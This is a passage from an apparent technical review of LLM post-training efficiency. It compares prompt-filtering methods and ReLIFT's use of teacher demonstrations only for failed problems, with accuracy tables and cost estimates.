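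Generating attempts only to discard them wastes compute. In *Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training*, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to predict how often the main model would solve each prompt. Their system generated attempts only for prompts with a predicted success rate near one half, which they had found to be the most efficient for training. On the MATH dataset, it identified these prompts 12.1 times faster than a filter that relied on generated attempts, and on another dataset it was 16.9 times faster. These speedups apply only to choosing prompts. For training as a whole, Gao and colleagues report that the method either gave the best accuracy or reached a similar accuracy in much less time.

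*SPEED-RL* (2025) saves attempts by testing each prompt in two stages. The model first makes four to eight attempts and makes the rest only if the prompt looks informative. If each prompt is allotted eight attempts in the first stage and 24 in all, dropping half of the prompts after the first stage would save a third of the attempts.

Filters like DAPO's tend to discard the hardest prompts. A prompt that the model solves 1% of the time has only a 15% chance of producing a success in 16 attempts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises DAPO for this and gives harder prompts more attempts. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 63%. As the success rate approaches zero, though, a demonstration becomes cheaper than generating attempts until one is accepted. At half a cent per attempt and $10 per demonstration, the two cost the same at a success rate of one in 2,000.

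Filtering doesn't always help. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that DAPO's filter held back accuracy after about 75 updates and made each update require considerably more computation. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026), training on logic problems in order of difficulty gave no consistent gain over random order, either with demonstrations or with reinforcement learning. That study ordered problems by their structure, so it doesn't test whether choosing prompts based on the model's own failures helps.

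None of these filters is used to decide when to ask a teacher for a demonstration. The experiments measure accuracy, training time or the number of attempts, so they support the general idea of an autocurriculum but provide no evidence that it reduces the number of demonstrations.

### Buying demonstrations only for failures

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods directly in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 mathematics problems, once with demonstrations and once with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did better on problems that the starting model solved in at least three of eight attempts. Demonstrations did better on problems it failed every time, but they made the model forget how to solve some easier ones.

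Their method, ReLIFT, therefore uses reinforcement learning for most of the training. At each step, the model makes eight attempts at each of 128 problems. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, ReLIFT adds a teacher's solution to a buffer, provided its final answer is correct. Once the buffer holds 64 solutions, the model trains on them in one supervised fine-tuning step.

Ma and colleagues compared ReLIFT with other ways of using the same problems. The accuracy below is an average over five mathematics benchmarks and one general benchmark.

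| Method | Demonstrations | GPU-hours | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 0 | 320 | 46.9% |
| Demonstrations only | 46,000 | 64 | 49.0% |
| Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 46,000 | 456 | 50.7% |
| Demonstrations on a subset, then reinforcement learning | 8,640 | 508 | 50.8% |
| LUFFY, which mixes teacher traces into reinforcement learning | 46,000 | 584 | 50.9% |
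| ReLIFT | 8,640 | 416 | 52.6% |

ReLIFT had the highest accuracy and used less than a fifth as many demonstrations as LUFFY. But targeting may not explain why it needed so few. The fourth row also used 8,640 demonstrations, not selected by failure, and did as well as the third row with 46,000. The two rows also differ in their reinforcement learning data, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that most of the 46,000 demonstrations were unnecessary even without targeting.

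The fairest estimate of what targeting adds is therefore the 1.8-point difference between the fourth row and ReLIFT. Even this difference includes the effect of timing, because ReLIFT spreads its demonstrations over the whole run.

Another experiment kept ReLIFT's timing and number of demonstrations but used problems that the model had solved at least once. Accuracy fell to 45.5%, which is 7.1 points below ReLIFT and slightly below reinforcement learning without demonstrations, so the choice of problems mattered. But the comparison overstates ReLIFT's advantage over collecting demonstrations for randomly chosen problems, because a random sample would have included some of the hardest problems, which this experiment excluded.

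The exact definition of failure mattered less. In shorter runs, Ma and colleagues also counted a problem as a failure if the model solved it once or twice in eight attempts. With a larger buffer for these looser rules, accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks stayed at about 49%, but the strictest rule, which counted only problems the model never solved, needed the fewest demonstrations.

ReLIFT finds the model's failures at almost no extra cost, because reinforcement learning needs the attempts anyway. If each of the 600 training steps used a new batch, the model made about 614,000 attempts, or 71 for every demonstration it used. A developer who generated these attempts solely to find failures would have to include their full cost in the cost of the demonstrations.

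How much money ReLIFT saves by using fewer demonstrations depends on who writes them. Ma and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 solutions of at most 8,192 tokens. At the DeepSeek price listed in *AnnoCaseLaw*, the 37,360 demonstrations that ReLIFT left out would have cost at most about $1,100. If human experts wrote them at $10 each, they would have cost about $374,000. ReLIFT's 416 GPU-hours would cost about $1,800 at $4.41 an hour, the H100 rental price in *AnnoCaseLaw*.

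Ma and colleagues didn't test human teachers. They collected all the solutions before training, so they counted the demonstrations the model used, not the ones someone had to produce. The experiment also doesn't test the theory's central prediction, because it doesn't measure how many demonstrations each method needs as the target error falls. The models were still wrong on about half of the benchmark questions, whereas the exponential reduction matters most at errors of 1% or less.

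### When the teacher fails or only corrects

Demonstrations for problems the student fails may cost more than average, because the teacher can fail on those problems too. In *Generalist Meets Specialists* (2026), researchers trained an agent to interpret traffic scenes. After reinforcement learning, they selected the questions with an average reward below 0.8 and had a teacher model solve each one from scratch. They kept a solution only if it passed checks of its evidence, format and result. If a teacher passes such checks on half of the hard questions, each accepted demonstration costs as much as two attempts on average.

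A teacher can also correct a student's attempt instead of writing a whole solution. In *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025), the teacher steps in where the student goes wrong, and the student then continues. Most tasks needed only one correction. A correction took an average of 811 tokens for mathematics and 1,260 for search tasks, including the text the teacher read.

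Some tasks remained unsolved even with the teacher's help. The researchers kept 200 such mathematics problems out of training. Fine-tuning on corrected attempts at other problems raised accuracy on these 200 from zero to 17.3%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 24.3%. For search tasks, the figures were 20.4% and 26.3%. A developer may therefore do better to train the model on other problems before buying expensive demonstrations for the hardest ones, because the model may learn to solve some of the hardest ones without help.

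Corrections make teaching cheaper but raise r, because a check costs more relative to the teacher's work. At equal token prices, an 811-token correction costs about a twelfth as much as a full 10,000-token trace. With Opus as the teacher and the attempt price used above, r would rise from 0.02 to about 0.25, and searching for failures could cut costs by at most a factor of four.
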